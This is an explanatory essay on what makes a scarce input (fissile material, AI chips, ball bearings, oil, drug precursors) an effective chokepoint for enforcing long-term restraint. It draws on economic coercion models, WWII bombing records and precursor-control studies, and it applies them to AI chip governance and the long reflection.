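# What makes a scarce input an effective chokepoint for enforcing restraint

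## What a chokepoint is and what restraint asks of it

A chokepoint is an input or a stage of production that an activity must pass through and that a few actors can withhold. The word comes from geography. In 2023 about a fifth of the oil the world consumed passed through the Strait of Hormuz, which is 21 miles across at its narrowest, so a crisis there moves fuel prices on every continent. Writers on trade and security now also use the word for factories, payment systems and undersea cables. Duncan Wood (2026), in *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power*, sorts chokepoints into six categories but warns against calling every shortage a chokepoint. A lack of skilled workers can hold an economy back for years, but usually nobody can shut off the supply of skill at a single place.

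Much of the writing on chokepoints is about the hazard they pose and how to spread the risk. A smaller literature examines whether a chokepoint could stop people from doing something dangerous or irreversible without anyone having to govern them. The aim in that case is restraint, which means keeping capable actors from doing a specified thing for as long as agreed.

Suppose a town in a dry summer agrees that nobody will set off fireworks until the rains come. The town's one constable cannot patrol every garden, but only two shops in the district sell rockets, and both agree to lock them away. The rockets are the input, the physical thing that the activity needs. The shops are the holders, because they can withhold it. A household that wants a display is a target, and a holder can be one too, if a shopkeeper also wants a display. Bypass is any way of getting a display without the shops' permission,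 such as buying rockets from a cousin in the next county, using last year's leftovers, mixing powder at home, or using marine flares instead. The sufficient quantity is the smallest amount of the input that lets an actor do the restrained thing. It depends on what the town is trying to prevent, since a household would need dozens of rockets to cause a noise problem but only one to start a wildfire.

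### The long reflection

Probably the most demanding restraint in the literature is the long reflection, a period in which humanity puts off irreversible choices while it works out what it wants. The philosopher Toby Ord described it in a 2020 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. Humanity would first get the risk of its own destruction under control, then reflect, for "as long as it needs to be", on what a good future would be, and only then build that future. Ord puts reflection before building because people may be unable to revise what they decide to do with the universe. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) quotes another philosopher, William MacAskill, who would spend "many centuries" on the question before anyone locks in a set of values or spreads across the stars. The reference entry *Long reflection* lists proposed lengths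 from centuries to millions of years.

A wait like that fails if one capable country or company goes ahead, since it may then have made the choice for everybody. A world government could be given the power to forbid this, and Nick Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that a general ability to survive very dangerous inventions would require far stronger policing and global governance than exist now. But a government able to watch every laboratory and launch site for centuries would be hard to dismantle afterwards, so setting one up might be one of the irreversible choices that the reflection is supposed to postpone. Controlling an input is less intrusive, at least in principle, because the holders refuse to supply one thing and the targets go on running their own affairs.

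The proposals that come closest to this concern AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a "Secure Chips Agreement" modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would export large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips only to states that an international agency had found compliant with its safeguards. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that also relies on controlling AI chips. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* describes AI's dependence on one very specific supply chain as a significant source of leverage, but is pessimistic about whether restraint would work in practice, especially between states.

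Goldstein and Salib worry instead about how much a society would have to give up. Free economies grow, and growth brings radical change. At 3 percent a year, an economy becomes more than 360 times larger in two centuries, so a society that wanted 200 years to prepare for such a change would first have to block it. Goldstein and Salib ask whether that would mean banning space colonisation and AI development. Their objection is strong against a period of reflection that freezes everything, but weaker against one that withholds a single input from a few specified acts. How much weaker depends on the input's other uses. Few people outside the nuclear industry would miss highly enriched uranium, but everyone would notice electricity rationing.

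### Concessions, delay and restraint

Holders can want quite different things from a chokepoint, and what counts as success changes with the aim.

Some holders of a scarce input withhold it to win concessions, as when a fireworks shop refuses to serve a customer until he pays last year's bill. States do the same with energy. Russia supplied about 40 percent of the European Union's imported natural gas at its peak, and it cut deliveries sharply after invading Ukraine, which Wood cites as a case of energy used as a weapon. This kind of withholding has to hurt only until the target gives way, and then supply can resume. It can also reduce the holder's power. Europe turned quickly, and at great cost, to shipped gas and renewables, which left Russia with less leverage.

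Other holders want to slow a rival, as the United States does with its export controls on advanced chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) suggests that controls on computing power may determine when other actors gain an AI capability, not whether they do. A delay is enough for a country that wants a lead, since a rival that smuggles in a tenth of the chips it wanted is still behind.

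Delay counts for little in restraint, because an actor that does the forbidden thing five years late has still done it. This makes restraint the hardest of the three aims, especially since the targets who matter most have the strongest motive and the most money. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and Bostrom judges that without its spies it would have needed only another year or two. Goldstein and Salib point out that an owner who hoards a resource risks losing everything, because scarcity prompts others to invent substitutes. They offer this as reassurance about monopolies, but the same market incentive works against a holder attempting restraint, since a tighter embargo raises the reward for getting around it.

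The longer restraint has to last, the more likely it is that somebody will bypass the chokepoint. If the chance of a bypass is the same small *p* each year, the chance that restraint lasts *T* years is (1 − *p*)^*T*. With *p* at 1 percent, restraint has a 61 percent chance of lasting fifty years, 37 percent of lasting a century and 13 percent of lasting two. For a 90 percent chance of lasting two centuries, the holders must reduce the yearly risk to about 1 in 1,900. A constant risk is a simplification. Holders may get better at enforcement, but technical knowledge also spreads, and the holders must keep their coalition together throughout, although each of them could profit by selling. Over the longest periods proposed for a long reflection, it is hard to believe that any supply chain would survive in a recognisable form.

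How long restraint must last also affects which sales are safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a presumption of approval for sales of AI chips between member states, but not for sales of the machines that make chips. Chips have a useful life of a few years, so the effect of an unwise chip sale fades, while a buyer of chip-making machines can keep producing new chips.

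Some kinds of restraint cannot survive a single leak. Most people and governments respond to threats and incentives, but Bostrom describes an "apocalyptic residual", the few who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. He also notes that the more destructive a single incident is, the harder it can be to cause and still put the world in serious danger. A holder can therefore tolerate more leaks when each does less harm. The effect of a leak also depends on whether the activity needs more of the input each time. A smuggler with enough plutonium for one bomb can make only one bomb. Training an advanced AI model takes an enormous amount of computing power, but running it takes much less, and anybody can copy the finished file. Sastry and colleagues warn that once a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) are public, a person with moderate expertise no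 longer needs the computing power used for training. A single trained model could therefore end the restraint everywhere if its weights became public.

### "Easy nukes"

A thought experiment by Bostrom illustrates what having no chokepoint would mean. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, the basis of both reactors and bombs. Later work showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physics had instead allowed anyone to set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current from a battery through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

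Szilard first tries secrecy, but he can persuade other physicists to stop publishing only by telling them why, which spreads the secret. Suppose the government then bans nuclear physics outside a few guarded sites. The expelled students and professors speculate about the reason, some of them guess correctly, and scientists abroad make the discovery on their own. The state can try to control the materials instead, but none of them is easy to remove. Even if it bans glassmaking and confiscates window panes, shards will lie about the landscape for decades. Some people will have hidden their batteries before the state can seize them, and the state itself cannot do without metal. It therefore has to police people, through paid informants, raids on homes, continuous digital monitoring, and perhaps execution on the spot for possession. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic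 one, order collapses and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

In reality, nine states have nuclear weapons, and experts do not believe that any terrorist group or other non-state actor has ever had one. Bostrom gives treaties and anti-proliferation work part of the credit, but those efforts could target a material that is scarce and hard to make. In his story, every household already owns enough material for a weapon, so a police state has to take the place of a chokepoint.

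The story is deliberately extreme, and most dangerous activities need inputs that are harder to get than glass but easier to get than plutonium. People can sometimes create a chokepoint themselves. To reduce the danger of engineered diseases, Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored firms could sell DNA synthesis as a service, instead of laboratories buying their own machines. Law would create this chokepoint, but it would last only as long as the machines stayed hard to build.

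### Four criteria

Whether withholding an input can produce restraint depends on four conditions. First, the input must have few producers, so that a small group acting together can cut off most of what a target could buy. Their power depends on their share of the supply and on how easily the target can turn elsewhere. Second, the input must have no substitutes, so that the target cannot carry on the restrained activity without it or with much less of it. Third, the producers must be able to detect bypass attempts early enough to stop them. Fourth, building an independent supply must take a long time, even for a rich and determined state.

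Sastry and colleagues made a similar list of four properties to answer the narrower question of why computing power is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. Computing power is detectable, because large-scale AI work takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that draw a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because whoever has a chip can stop others from using it, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and measure their speed. Finally, its supply chain is extremely concentrated. They rate computing power high on all four, and rate data, algorithms and human talent high on none.

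Concentration is the same as having few producers. Detectability is close to the visibility of bypass, but it mainly concerns large-scale use of the chips, and restraint also requires detecting smuggling and secret factories. Being a holder already implies excludability. Quantifiability allows people to state a sufficient quantity and check who is near it. The size of that quantity also matters. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how to verify international AI agreements, finds that actors can divert chips more easily when a violation needs fewer of them, though there is no measurable cluster size at which chip tracking breaks down completely.

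Sastry and colleagues leave substitutes and build time off their list, but they discuss both. They note that the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, took decades and billions of dollars to develop. They also expect progress in hardware and software to erode controls, as developers reach the same capability with less computing power. They can leave both properties off the list because they have a regulator in mind, and they advise regulators to review their thresholds at least once a year. A coalition that wants to keep one limit in place for fifty years can't adjust it this way, so these two properties may well determine whether its chokepoint works.

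We can test the criteria on four inputs. Of these, states have tried longest to control fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that a nuclear weapon requires. Leading-edge chips are the most advanced processors, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 percent of those used in AI hardware, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Any attempt to settle other star systems would have to begin with space launch, which lifts cargo off the Earth. Every activity that anyone might want to restrain needs energy, but so does nearly everything else, so whoever controls the supply would struggle to withhold it from one use alone.

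## Few producers: how much power a share of supply gives

A holder can have power over the countries that buy an input without owning every source of it, but it isn't obvious how much power a given share brings. Most work on this question is by political scientists and economists who study trade and finance. They usually consider how to win concessions rather than enforce restraint, but much of their reasoning applies to restraint too.

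### What control of a hub allows

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Farrell and Newman, argues that money and information end up flowing through a few hubs because banks and internet companies gain most by joining the network that everybody else already uses. A state with authority over a hub can shut others out of it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also watch who uses the hub and for what, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can observe everyone else.

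Their main example is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks. It served roughly 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977, and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. The United States and its allies can both read SWIFT's traffic and exclude banks from it, as long as they agree. The United States can make internet companies hand over information, but it lacks the domestic institutions to make them cut off another country. A state therefore needs legal powers as well as a hub on its territory, and when the hubs are in several countries, their governments have to act together.

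Watching helps the holders of a chokepoint notice attempts to bypass it, but this panopticon effect is weaker for a firm that makes a physical input. Its order book records the first buyer but not anyone that buyer resells to. A holder that turns a customer away also no longer sees what that customer does next, so using the chokepoint can weaken the panopticon effect. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly on the communications infrastructure of world trade and planned to use it against its enemies' economies. Germany responded to Britain's control of undersea cables by trying to develop wireless.

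Farrell and Newman exclude commodities that have many suppliers and need no shared infrastructure. To measure how much power a share of ordinary supply gives, we need to estimate the economic cost of losing it.

### From a share of supply to a price

In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) model a country whose firms buy an input from several foreign suppliers. The suppliers' versions are imperfect substitutes. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily a buyer can replace one version with another. The controlled share, ω, is the fraction of the country's spending on foreign supplies that goes to the holders.

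The price index *P* is the lowest cost at which a buyer can put together one unit of the combined input. In the standard model with a constant elasticity, it is

*P* = (*a*₁*p*₁^(1−σ) + *a*₂*p*₂^(1−σ) + …)^(1/(1−σ))

where *p*₁ is the first supplier's price, *a*₁ is a weight for how useful its version is, and so on for the others. Each supplier adds one term to the sum. When buyers minimise their costs, a supplier's fraction of the sum equals its fraction of their spending. If the holders withdraw, their terms disappear and the sum shrinks to (1 − ω) of its former size. Clayton and colleagues assume that the remaining suppliers keep their prices unchanged. Dividing the new index by the old one then gives the factor by which the basket's price rises:

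(1 − ω)^(1/(1−σ)) = (1/(1 − ω))^(1/(σ−1)), for σ above 1.

Suppose the holders control 80 percent of supply, so 1/(1 − ω) is 5. Clayton and colleagues set σ at 6 for goods and non-financial services. The exponent is then one fifth, and withdrawing the holders' supply makes the basket about 1.4 times as expensive. For financial services they set σ at 1.78, so the exponent is about 1.28 and the same withdrawal makes the basket about 8 times as expensive.

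| Share the holders withdraw | Share left outside | Price factor at σ = 6 | Price factor at σ = 1.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 1.4 | 8 |
| 90% | 10% | 1.6 | 19 |
| 99% | 1% | 2.5 | 370 |

The price depends on how much of the supply the holders do not control. Each time that share halves, the price rises by the same factor, about 1.15 at σ = 6 and 2.4 at σ = 1.78. Moving from 98 to 99 percent control therefore raises the price by the same factor as moving from 50 to 75 percent.

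This also means that one small outside producer can undo much of the control. If its share of supply grows from 1 to 10 percent, the price factor for finance drops from 370 to 19, while growth from 10 to 20 percent lowers it only to 8. A provider with 10 percent of the market would be enough for a medium-sized economy to withstand much of the pressure. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) argues that American officials, who often take comfort in the small size of China's payment systems, are confusing market share with power.

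Russia may be an example of this. After its 2014 invasion of Crimea, it built a domestic payment-messaging system and began to connect to Chinese ones. In one data series, the share of Russia's foreign financial services that came from the United States and its allies fell from about 93 percent to 84 percent. Clayton and colleagues estimate that this, together with a drop in Russia's overall use of foreign finance, roughly halved the coalition's financial power over Russia. They suggest that this loss of power may partly explain why the sanctions after 2022 had a limited effect. But much of the series is interpolated, and another source shows only a slight decline, so the case illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence for it.

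In the formula, the price rises without limit as the share ω approaches 1. It also rises without limit at any share as σ approaches 1, because production cannot go on without every supplier's version. A holder with 5 percent of an irreplaceable input would then have as much power as one with all of it.

### American and Chinese power

A more expensive basket of inputs hurts a country only to the extent that the country relies on it. Clayton and colleagues therefore also account for how much a country spends on each sector, how much of that it buys abroad, and how well its own producers can replace those imports. They define a holder's power as the profit that firms in the target country would lose without the holder's inputs. This is the most a holder can demand, because the target would refuse anything that cost it more.

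They apply the measure to 2019 trade data, first for the United States and China alone and then for a coalition around each. The American coalition includes the euro area, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, among others. The Chinese coalition adds Russia, Belarus, Syria and Iran. The losses below are in log points, which are close to percentages when small.

| Holder | Average share of foreign finance | Average share of other foreign inputs | Loss in Vietnam | Loss in Singapore |
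|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 22% | 9% | 1.4 | 6.2 |
| American coalition | 78% | 54% | 12.0 | 34.0 |
| China alone | 5% | 12% | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Chinese coalition | 5% | 16% | 7.0 | 8.2 |

China's power comes almost entirely from manufactured goods, except mainly in the case of Singapore, a financial centre with close ties to China. Finance accounts for less than a tenth of a point of China's 6.8 points over Vietnam. The United States gets a large part of its power from finance, although most countries spend little on it. Financial services account for about 27 of the 37 points that the American coalition could inflict on the United Arab Emirates.

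Allies greatly increase the power of the United States. It could by itself inflict a loss of 1.4 points on Vietnam, but with its coalition the loss would be 12.0 points, because Vietnam would otherwise turn to the allies for supplies. China's partners add little to its power because they sell few goods that could replace Chinese ones.

These figures are losses of profit, and the losses as a share of national income are much smaller, because on one simple version of the model profits are only a fifth of that income. The United States has more power over Mexico than over any other country listed, at 13.8 points, which would be less than 3 percent of Mexican income. The American coalition's power over the largest economies is smaller still, at 4.9 points for India and 4.2 for China, since big countries make more of what they need at home. This is a problem for enforcing restraint, because the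 countries most capable of doing something dangerous on a large scale are often big.

### When a target would rather pay

A threat of economic loss works only if the target minds the loss more than it wants the forbidden thing. A government that expects a weapon or technology to decide its survival may well accept a 4 percent fall in profits. To restrain such a government, the holders have to keep it from getting the input. The price factor can be a misleading guide to whether they can, because a factor of 370 describes the cost of replacing everything a country's firms used to buy, and a government with one forbidden project needs only enough for that project.

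How much restraint a share of supply gives depends on the sufficient quantity, which is the amount of the input a forbidden project needs. Suppose the world makes 1,000 tonnes of the input a year and the holders control 99 percent of it, leaving 10 tonnes to an outside producer. If a project needs 5 tonnes, the outside producer can supply two projects a year, so the holders' share doesn't prevent them. If a project needs 500 tonnes, the outside producer would take fifty years to supply one.

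The assumption of constant prices also implies that the outside producer can sell any amount at its old price, which is plausible when the target is a small country. But a target the size of China, or many targets cut off at once, would quickly use up a small producer's capacity. The holders would then have more control than the formula suggests, at least until the producer expands.

Clayton and colleagues estimate losses over the medium run, after buyers have fully rearranged their purchases, and leave for later research how long new capacity takes to build. Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Economic Power in International Trade*, look at the short run instead. They hold prices fixed, let buyers and sellers redirect lost trade only to existing partners, and assume that 30 percent of the displaced trade is not replaced. In their model, a complete break in trade between the United States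 and China reduces economic activity by 1.4 percent in China and 0.6 percent in the United States.

Real cases probably fall between the first model, in which domestic producers can expand at once, and the second, in which suppliers cannot expand at all. If a rival factory takes ten years to build, a holder's power is roughly that of the second model at the start of the decade and that of the first at the end.

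Bhattathiripad and Veetil also measure the loss to the country that imposes a break. In the median pair of countries, one side inflicts more than four times the loss it bears. A break between Canada and the United States would reduce activity by 9.3 percent in Canada and 1.0 percent in the United States. Even a small loss may be hard for a holder to accept if it must last fifty years.

Finally, the estimates are sensitive to σ, which economists find hard to measure. If σ for finance were 3 instead of 1.78, losing 90 percent of supply would make the basket about 3 times as expensive, not 19 times.

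### Counting by firm, country and stage

Trade data come in broad categories, which can hide a chokepoint. Clayton and colleagues put all goods and non-financial services into a single sector for their main estimates, and they note that this may mask Chinese control of rare earths. Their results change little when they divide the economy into 45 sectors, but even those are far too broad to pick out one machine or one mineral. Mertens, in *Geoeconomic Power and Vulnerability*, argues for looking at single products, because a firm may sell one product that nobody can replace and others that buyers could easily get elsewhere.

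After choosing a product, we still have to decide whether to count shares by firm or by country. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a common measure of concentration, adds up the squares of the producers' shares. Ten firms with a tenth of the market each give an index of 0.10, which looks competitive. But if nine of them are in one country and the tenth is in another, the index by country is 0.82, and a single government could order 90 percent of supply withheld. The number of firms still matters because it is a rough guide to how many organisations know how to make the product.

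The choice also affects whom a holder has to persuade. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) gives the example of the United States trying to keep advanced chip-making tools out of China. The United States could press ASML, the Dutch firm that makes them, or press the Dutch government to restrict ASML's exports. A firm considers only its own losses, so it may give in to a demand that is bad for its country as a whole, while a government considers the wider damage and may resist for longer. But the government can also be the better target, because the United States can threaten one Dutch industry to change what another sells.

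Even the right index can mislead, because it doesn't reflect which producers belong to the holders' coalition. Five equal producers that all belong to it control the whole supply, yet their index is only 0.20. A holder with 60 percent of supply and one outside competitor with 40 percent controls far less, even though the index is higher, at 0.52.

Most complex products also pass through several stages of production, each with its own ω. The holders' power depends on the stage they control most tightly. Suppose they control 30 percent of the mining of some metal, 50 percent of its refining, and 99 percent of the machines that shape it. A target without the machines cannot finish the product however much metal it has, so an average across the stages would understate the holders' power. Machines that the target already owns, however, will keep running.

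An embargo is also much less likely to fail when the holders control different stages of production than when they all produce at the same stage. Suppose three holders each have a 90 percent chance of keeping to an embargo, independently of the others. If all three make the same thing, a target needs only one of them to sell, so the embargo has a 73 percent chance of holding. If each is the sole producer at a different stage, the target needs all three to sell, so the chance rises to 99.9 percent. Real holders face many of the same pressures, so their decisions would not be independent and the gap would be narrower.

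### Where concentration comes from

Mertens identifies four origins of chokepoints: international network effects, technological advantages, localised raw materials and monopsonies. They differ in how useful they are for restraint and how long they are likely to last.

A monopsonist, or dominant buyer, can ruin a supplier by refusing its goods, but this restrains only activities that depend on the income from those sales. Network effects protect a hub such as SWIFT because no bank wants to leave alone, but they protect it less if many banks leave together, and few dangerous activities depend on a network. Holders of raw materials found in only a few places have an advantage that rivals cannot copy, although someone may find a new deposit. A technological advantage, such as ASML's, lasts only until another firm learns to make the same thing. Clayton and colleagues used language models to analyse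 earnings calls and analysts' reports, and found that Chinese companies responded to American semiconductor controls by spending more on research and development.

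## No substitutes: how a denied buyer makes do

Controlling 99 percent of an input's supply achieves little if the target can get by without it. The elasticity σ summarizes all of a buyer's alternatives in one number, but economists estimate it from ordinary trade, in which few buyers are desperate. A holder who plans to use the input to enforce restraint has to know what the specific alternatives are.

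A denied buyer can accept a worse grade of the same input. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of the best AI chips to China, and the chip designer Nvidia responded with versions that exchanged data just slowly enough to be legal. *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (Stimson Center, 2024) points out that Chinese developers could compensate by buying more of them. A country cut off from rich uranium deposits can likewise mine poorer ore.

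Buyers can also switch to a different input, or use less of it in each unit they produce. Germany used less explosive in each shell near the end of the Second World War by mixing it with rock salt, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945). AI developers do the same whenever a better algorithm lets them train a model with less computing power. A manufacturer can redesign a product so that it no longer needs the input. A buyer can also achieve the same goal another way, as when a drug dealer who cannot get the chemicals to make a drug imports the finished drug instead.

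### Essential goods and essential uses

In *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963), the economist Mancur Olson asked how Britain, which depended on trade more than any other nation, avoided famine during the Napoleonic War and both world wars. A VoxEU column on his work quotes his view that it is "the type of use that distinguishes a necessity from a luxury", not the type of good. Olson did not regard food as essential in itself, though nearly everyone else did, including the German leaders who sent submarines to cut it off.

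Olson's argument is about the margin, the last units people use. Suppose a household uses 100 litres of water a day, 5 for drinking and 95 for washing and watering the lawn. If it loses 20 litres a day, the lawn turns brown but nobody goes thirsty. Olson held that at the margin, a dollar's worth of food has about the same strategic value as a dollar's worth of anything else. If food had more, a sensible government would already have shifted spending from other things to food.

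Before the Second World War, Britain got nearly two-thirds of its calories from abroad. By 1942 its food imports had fallen to half their rate in the first nine months of the war, and a substantial increase in home production made up only part of the loss. Yet calories per person stayed roughly constant, and in 1942 death rates among children and adult civilians were lower than in 1939. The government never had to ration bread or potatoes during the war. Some countries that had been closer to self-sufficiency did worse, because they were poorer and had less inessential consumption to give up, or because their economies were too fragmented to adjust efficiently.

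Olson also criticised the models that planners used to choose bombing targets. Those models assumed that every unit of output takes a fixed amount of each input, so that

output = min(*x*₁/*a*₁, *x*₂/*a*₂, …)

where *x*₁ is the available amount of the first input, *a*₁ is the amount that each unit requires, and so on. If a factory has just enough of everything and loses half of any one input, it loses half its output, however minor the input. The crippling blow follows entirely from the assumption that nobody substitutes. Olson did accept that substitution has limits. He thought that disruption fails mainly when the economy is rich, so that a good has many inessential uses, and when some of the supply still gets through.

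A denied buyer can give the forbidden project first call on whatever supply remains, which is discouraging for a holder who wants restraint. Germany made this kind of choice with nitrogen, which it needed for both fertiliser and explosives. Farms were due to receive 54 percent of the supply in the 1943–44 crop year, so Germany could lose more than half of its nitrogen before it had to take any from munitions. Bombing then reduced output from about 75,000 tons a month to about 20,000. Germany first cut the farms' allocation and later planned to eliminate it. Explosives production fell only at the end of 1944, when the farms' share was nearly gone.

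### Ball bearings and oil

In 1943 Allied planners believed they had found an input that German industry could not do without. Aircraft makers alone used 2.4 million ball bearings a month, and about half of Germany's output came from plants around the Bavarian town of Schweinfurt. American bombers attacked the plants on 17 August, and in September production there fell to 35 percent of its earlier level. A second raid on 14 October again did severe damage, but the Americans lost 62 of the 228 bombers that the United States Strategic Bombing Survey counted on that raid, and they did not return for four months.

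The Germans used those months well. They appointed an official with unlimited priority for men and materials, who began to disperse the industry. Most of the machine tools had survived better than the buildings around them. Engineers redesigned equipment to take other types of bearings. This was often easy, because much of the equipment had used ball bearings where plain ones, with no rolling parts, would do. Factories also drew on their stocks.

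Sweden also sent Germany 3,921 tonnes of bearings and parts in the first nine months of 1943, according to Hansard (1943), the record of the British Parliament. This was only slightly less per month than in 1942. The Allies tried to buy up the Swedish supply, but in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Winant) to the Secretary of State*, the American ambassador passed on a secret report that small sizes were still reaching Germany.

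By the autumn of 1944, bearing production was back to its earlier level. The Survey, which had German factory records and interviews with the officials in charge, found no evidence that the raids had any measurable effect on essential war production. It did not separate the effect of substitution from the effects of stocks, imports and repairs.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Cost of Schweinfurt* (2010) argues that the attack failed because the Allies did not keep it up. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, recalled that stocks of bearings would have lasted only six to eight weeks, and that factories sent men with knapsacks to collect each day's supply. He thought the Allies had thrown away a success, but he agreed that a lack of bearings had not stopped any tank or plane from being built.

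The Allies did keep up their later campaign against oil. Germany had little crude oil and had already built plants to make synthetic fuel, so it was already using its main substitute when the bombing began. It lost access to Romania's oilfields in August 1944. The largest synthetic plant, Leuna, was hit by 22 attacks and 18,328 tons of bombs, about one and a half times the tonnage dropped on the whole bearing industry. Repair crews once had it running within two days, but over the year it averaged 9 percent of capacity. Output from all the synthetic plants fell from 316,000 tons a month to 17,000 by September. Stocks were practically exhausted within six months, and early in 1945 Soviet forces overran 1,200 German tanks that had no fuel.

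Germany had fewer substitutes for oil than for ball bearings, but the Allies bombed the oil plants far more persistently, so it is hard to say whether the lack of substitutes or the persistence of the bombing mattered more. Even a deep cut in an important input could take a long time to have an effect. Synthetic rubber production fell to about a sixth of its wartime peak, yet the Survey found no indication that the shortage had limited the German army before the war ended.

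### A crackdown on drug precursors

A much smaller intervention was measured better. In mid-1995 the US government disrupted the supply of precursors, the chemicals used to make methamphetamine, by acting against suppliers who diverted them to the illegal trade. In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) followed the California market before and after the disruption.

| Measure | Change | Recovery |
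|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Original level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Near earlier level within 18 months |
| Hospital admissions | Fell 50% | Near earlier level within 18 months |
| Treatment admissions | Fell 35% | Near earlier level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50% | Near earlier level within 18 months |

Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell by 55 percent. Hospital admissions for heroin, cocaine and marijuana did not change, so a general shift in drug use or policing is unlikely to have been responsible. There was no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

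The price spike is less certain than the fall in use. Reuter and Caulkins (2003), in *Does precursor regulation make a difference?*, had earlier found no increase in a federal price series for 1995, although drug tests of arrestees showed a substantial downturn in five western cities. They also argued that the benefit of such a measure depends more on its cumulative effect than on its peak. If hospital admissions fall by half and then return steadily to normal over 18 months, the measure prevents four and a half months' worth of admissions. That is well worth having for public health, but it would be a failure as restraint, because producers never stopped making the drug and were soon making nearly as much as before.

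Traffickers recovered partly by turning to other precursors and to other distributors at home and abroad, according to the Office of Justice Programs' *Methamphetamine Precursor Chemical Control 1990s*. American states later restricted pharmacy sales of medicines that contain precursors. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) estimated that these restrictions reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36 percent. But the price of the drug did not change. Another study found that the state laws more than doubled the cost of domestic production, but that imports from Mexico offset 62 to 83 percent of the effect on prices.

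*Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025) reviews that study and 25 others. They covered 37 interventions, of which 14 were effective. The ones that failed had targeted chemicals that producers were not using, targeted small operators, or left other sources open. Controls on methamphetamine precursors typically worked for four months to two years. A 1989 law disrupted the heroin market for two to five years. Giommoni and colleagues attribute this longer disruption to heroin producers having fewer workable chemical substitutes and to the difficulty of moving production.

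The longest effect followed a 2006 rule on a chemical used in making cocaine. The chemical is a direct substitute for one that regulators had controlled since 1989, and American production and exports of it had surged in the early 2000s. After the rule, indicators of cocaine supply and use stayed low for at least seven years. Closing off the obvious alternative may therefore make a control's effect last much longer, though Giommoni and colleagues want to see the same pattern in other countries before they rely on effects this large.

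### Why substitution grows with time

An embargo usually hurts most in its first months or years, when the target still has machines designed for the missing input and workers who know how to use nothing else. The target can draw on stocks and cut its least valuable uses almost at once, but redesigning a product takes longer, and developing a new process or building a new industry takes longer still. If the holders withdraw 90 percent of supply and σ rises from 1.78 to 6 as buyers adapt, the price factor from the formula for σ falls from 19 to 1.6, even though the holders still withhold the same amount.

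The Stimson Center describes this process in China's chip industry. Chinese companies had neglected local suppliers because foreign products were better and cheaper, and years of government funding had achieved little. American controls took away the foreign option and gave local suppliers willing customers. Huawei, for example, replaced the American firm Qualcomm's chips in one of its phones. This is good evidence that controls strengthen the incentive to substitute. However, replacing a phone chip does not show that Chinese companies can replace leading AI chips, and a strong incentive does not guarantee success by any particular date.

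The best grades of an input tend to take the longest to replace. Schweinfurt was back at full output of ordinary bearings in about a year, but American company officials cited in the *National Security Assessment of the Anti-Friction Bearings Industry* said that rebuilding a lost capability to make superprecision bearings would take at least four years.

A denied buyer gets through if its stocks and savings in use last until engineers finish the slower remedies. Germany managed this with bearings, helped by a four-month pause in the bombing. It failed with oil, and had not finished its programme of underground plants when the war ended.

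### Physical and economic necessity

Most inputs that people call essential are economic necessities, which buyers need because the alternatives cost too much or because existing machines use them. Designers often used ball bearings out of habit. An air force came closer to truly requiring liquid fuel, but Germany could make that fuel from coal instead of oil. An economic necessity lasts only until somebody finds an acceptable alternative and has time to adopt it. A government that cares enough about a project will accept alternatives that no business would.

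An input is physically necessary when the laws of nature rule out doing the act without it. A fission bomb needs atoms that split and release enough neutrons to keep a chain reaction going, and iron can't do that however much a buyer spends. Similarly, no chemical process can make a denied element out of other elements. Time and money can't remove such a requirement, so it is a much better basis for restraint than a requirement that rests on cost.

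Even an input with no substitute must be something a holder can withhold. The explosives in German shells needed nitrogen, but air is mostly nitrogen, so bombers could only destroy the plants that turned it into usable compounds. It may also be unclear how much of an essential input a buyer needs. AI needs computation, but no known physical law fixes how much a given capability requires.

An input can be physically necessary for one method without being necessary for the result. A nuclear explosion requires fissile material, but destroying a city does not. The British raids on Hamburg in 1943 killed tens of thousands of people with conventional bombs. Holders of a scarce input therefore have to decide whether they want to prevent a method or a result.

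### Listing the routes

We can test an input by listing every known route to the restrained act and checking whether all of them depend on it. In the town that banned fireworks, every route to a rocket display may go through the two shops. But if the town really wants to prevent wildfires, the list must also include bonfires and cigarettes, which locking away the rockets does not stop.

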